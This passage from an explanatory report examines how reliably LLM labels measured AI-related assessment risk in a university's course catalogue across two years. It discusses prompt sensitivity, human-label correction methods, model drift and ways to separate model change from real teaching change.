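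The study's measure is harsh on borderline results. If chance alone would produce a difference 4.9% of the time according to the human labels and 5.1% of the time according to the model's, the study counts the model's conclusion as wrong, although the two results are practically the same. Such borderline cases had the highest error rates, but large differences produced errors too. The models studied are also old by late 2026, though they include the one VUB used.

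Changing only the wording of a prompt can move a total by more than the 12-point change VUB reported between its two years. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. VUB used the same prompt in both years, so prompt wording does not explain its change. An institution should also choose its model and prompt before it sees any totals, and publish all the combinations it tried.

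Baumann and colleagues also found that using 100 human labels and no model led to false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% for uncorrected model labels. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false differences, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

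### Using probabilities instead of labels

Wang and Li got better results from combining human and model labels when they used the model's probability for every category instead of only its most likely label. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to state these probabilities. Two course sheets with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for Clear would then count as 0.51 and 0.99 instead of 1 each. If an expert grades both "not Clear", the first sheet needs a smaller correction than the second.

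The texts were news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. The test was how closely each method reproduced differences between groups of texts, such as hate speech on different platforms, that the full set of human labels showed. With three models and three datasets, there were nine comparisons:

| | Probabilities better than labels | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| No human correction | 5 of 9 | |
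| Prediction-powered inference | 9 of 9 | 3.4–20.8% |
| Design-based supervised learning | 9 of 9 | 0.6–4.1% |

The gain is smaller for design-based supervised learning, probably because it already uses the human labels to estimate how reliable each grade is. With probabilities, it was also more accurate than using the same human labels alone in all nine comparisons. Baumann and colleagues found less favourable results for such methods, but they counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance, while Wang and Li measured the size of the error.

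For the comments and protest reports, however, uncorrected probabilities came closer to the human result than those corrected by design-based supervised learning in five of six comparisons. The models' errors had little effect on these comparisons, and correcting them with a few hundred human labels added more random error than it removed. This is a poor reason to skip the check, because a university can't know in advance whether its model's errors are harmless.

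VUB could have used this method without access to GPT-4o's internal token probabilities, because Wang and Li asked for the probabilities in the prompt.

### VUB's second-year totals

In July 2025, VUB's team scanned the 2025–2026 catalogue with GPT-4o and the same prompt. Clear risk fell from 60.3% to 48.2%, while Potential risk rose from 15.2% to 21.9% and Low risk from 24.5% to 29.9%. Verbeken and colleagues warn that dropped or added courses may explain some of this change, so they repeated the comparison for 3,892 courses that they could confidently match between the two years.

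They report that the results for these courses were "consistent with the full-sample analysis" and conclude that genuine improvement occurred. Their tables show a fall in both cases, but it is much smaller for the matched courses. The last row below does not appear in their paper. It comes from subtracting the matched courses from the full totals:

| | Clear risk, first year | Clear risk, second year | Change in points |
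|---|---|---|---|
| All courses | 2,824 of 4,684 (60.3%) | 2,253 of 4,675 (48.2%) | −12.1 |
| Matched courses | 2,415 of 3,892 (62.1%) | 2,134 of 3,892 (54.8%) | −7.2 |
| All other courses | 409 of 792 (51.6%) | 119 of 783 (15.2%) | −36.4 |

The changes are calculated before rounding. The fall among matched courses was 7.2 points, 40% smaller than the headline figure. The total number of Clear grades fell by 571, and the other courses accounted for 290 of that fall, although they made up only about 17% of the catalogue. The 7.2-point fall is therefore the better estimate of how much the grades of continuing courses changed.

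The 15.2% is strikingly low. The 783 courses in that group could be new ones written with AI already in mind, or old ones that were hard to match because their code or title had changed. The script might also have extracted their text differently, and Verbeken and colleagues acknowledge that scraping could have caused some variation. Reading 50 of their sheets would probably show which explanation is right.

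### Random variation and the net shift

The transition table for the matched courses shows how individual grades changed:

| First year | Second year: Clear | Second year: Potential | Second year: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,847 | 412 | 156 | 2,415 |
| Potential | 189 | 298 | 156 | 643 |
| Low | 98 | 156 | 580 | 834 |
| Total | 2,134 | 866 | 892 | 3,892 |

The grade changed for 1,167 courses (30%), improving for 724 and getting worse for 443. "Potential risk" was the least stable grade, and fewer than half of the courses given it in the first year kept it.

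Some grades would have changed even if every sheet had stayed the same, because the model's grades vary between runs. If the text, prompt and model are the same, nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. A course is then as likely to go from Clear to Potential as from Potential to Clear, so the numbers moving in each direction should be about equal:

| Grades | Improved | Got worse | Difference |
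|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and Potential | 412 | 189 | 223 |
| Clear and Low | 156 | 98 | 58 |
| Potential and Low | 156 | 156 | 0 |
| Total | 724 | 443 | 281 |

Random variation could therefore account for at most about 886 of the changes, made up of the 443 courses that got worse and an equal number that improved. That would require a flip rate of 23%, far above the 3.5% for GPT-4o on financial news. VUB's own flip rate is unknown. If it were 6%, random variation would account for about 234 changes, and most of the others would need another cause, even among the improvements and declines that offset each other.

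Random variation cannot explain why so many more courses improved than got worse. If each of the 1,167 changes had been equally likely to go either way, about 584 would have been improvements, give or take 17. The actual number was 724, which is 140 more than expected and over eight times that margin.

Results for single programmes are less certain. Verbeken and colleagues report that the Clear share fell by 20 to 65 points in several programmes, with the largest falls in practice-oriented ones such as physiotherapy, and suggest that these programmes responded most actively to the emails. But GPT-4o was least reliable on internships and practical courses, so small changes in those sheets, or in the model, could have changed many grades. In a programme with 20 courses, a 20-point fall takes only four changed grades.

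### What could have caused the shift

The model may have changed between the two scans, since Verbeken and colleagues name GPT-4o without a dated version. There is no evidence that this happened at VUB, but a fairly modest change in error rates would be enough to produce the whole headline change, even if no course had improved. Suppose that 57.6% of sheets deserved Clear risk in both years. A model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would label 60.3% of sheets Clear risk. If the sensitivity then fell to 80% and the specificity rose to 95%, it would label 48.2% Clear risk. These are the two pairs of rates assumed earlier for the first year.

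If the error rates stayed the same, the real change was larger than the reported one. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows algebraically that subtracting one year from the other cancels out the false alarm rate and leaves the true difference multiplied by $se + sp - 1$, where $se$ is the sensitivity and $sp$ the specificity. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the multiplier is 0.7, so the reported fall of 7.2 points in the matched courses would mean that the true share fell by about 10 points.

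The sheets may also have changed, either because lecturers changed their assessments or because they only added a sentence about AI rules.

### How to compare two years

The most useful step is to grade the old text again. VUB stored its scraped pages, so it can run the first year's sheets through the same model as the second year's. Suppose the matched courses' old sheets now came out at 59.1% Clear:

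| Text | Run | Clear risk |
|---|---|---|
| First year | First | 62.1% |
| First year | New | 59.1% |
| Second year | New | 54.8% |

The text is the same in the first two rows, so the fall of 3.0 points would come from the model, the software around it or random variation. The remaining 4.3 points would come from changes in the text. VUB should grade both catalogues in a single run, in mixed order, with one dated snapshot of any model, so that changes in the service affect both years equally.

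A fixed validation set can reveal changes in the model, and Verbeken and colleagues advise institutions to consider keeping one. The team would have experts grade 200 sheets once, store the exact text and run the model on it before each scan. If the model matched the experts on 170 sheets one year and 150 the next, the sheets could not be the cause. But the set becomes less useful as newer sheets change. Sheets from 2024 contain few AI rules, so they are a poor test of how well the model grades the rules that lecturers have added since.

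Each year therefore needs its own random sample. Fang and colleagues advise stratifying the expert-labelled documents by time period if a study compares periods. The experts should grade old and new sheets in mixed order without knowing the year, because their standards can change too. With 200 new expert grades per year and the error rates from the invented check, the difference between two years would be uncertain by about 7.5 points either way, which is too much to confirm a fall of 7.2 points. With 600 per year, the uncertainty would be about 4.3 points. Grading the same courses in both years would probably reduce it further, since most courses change little.

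None of this shows whether teaching changed. To find out, the university has to check some courses, for example by comparing the assignment instructions students received each year. Of the matched courses, 568 left Clear risk. Suppose VUB checked 60 of them and found that 15 had put more of the assessment under supervision, 30 had only edited the sheet, and 15 had changed neither. An estimated 25% of the 568 would then have changed their assessment, with a 95% interval from 16% to 37%, or roughly 90 to 210 courses. The sample should also include courses that stayed in Clear risk, because some may have changed their assessment without updating the sheet.

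Even a real change in teaching might not be due to the emails, since lecturers heard about AI from many other sources that year. VUB had no email address for 403 courses. Comparing their grades with the rest would give a first indication of the emails' effect, although courses without an address may differ in other ways. For its next scan, the university could email the lecturers of a randomly chosen half of the courses before they update their sheets, and email the others afterwards. The difference between the two halves in the next catalogue would then show the effect of the emails.
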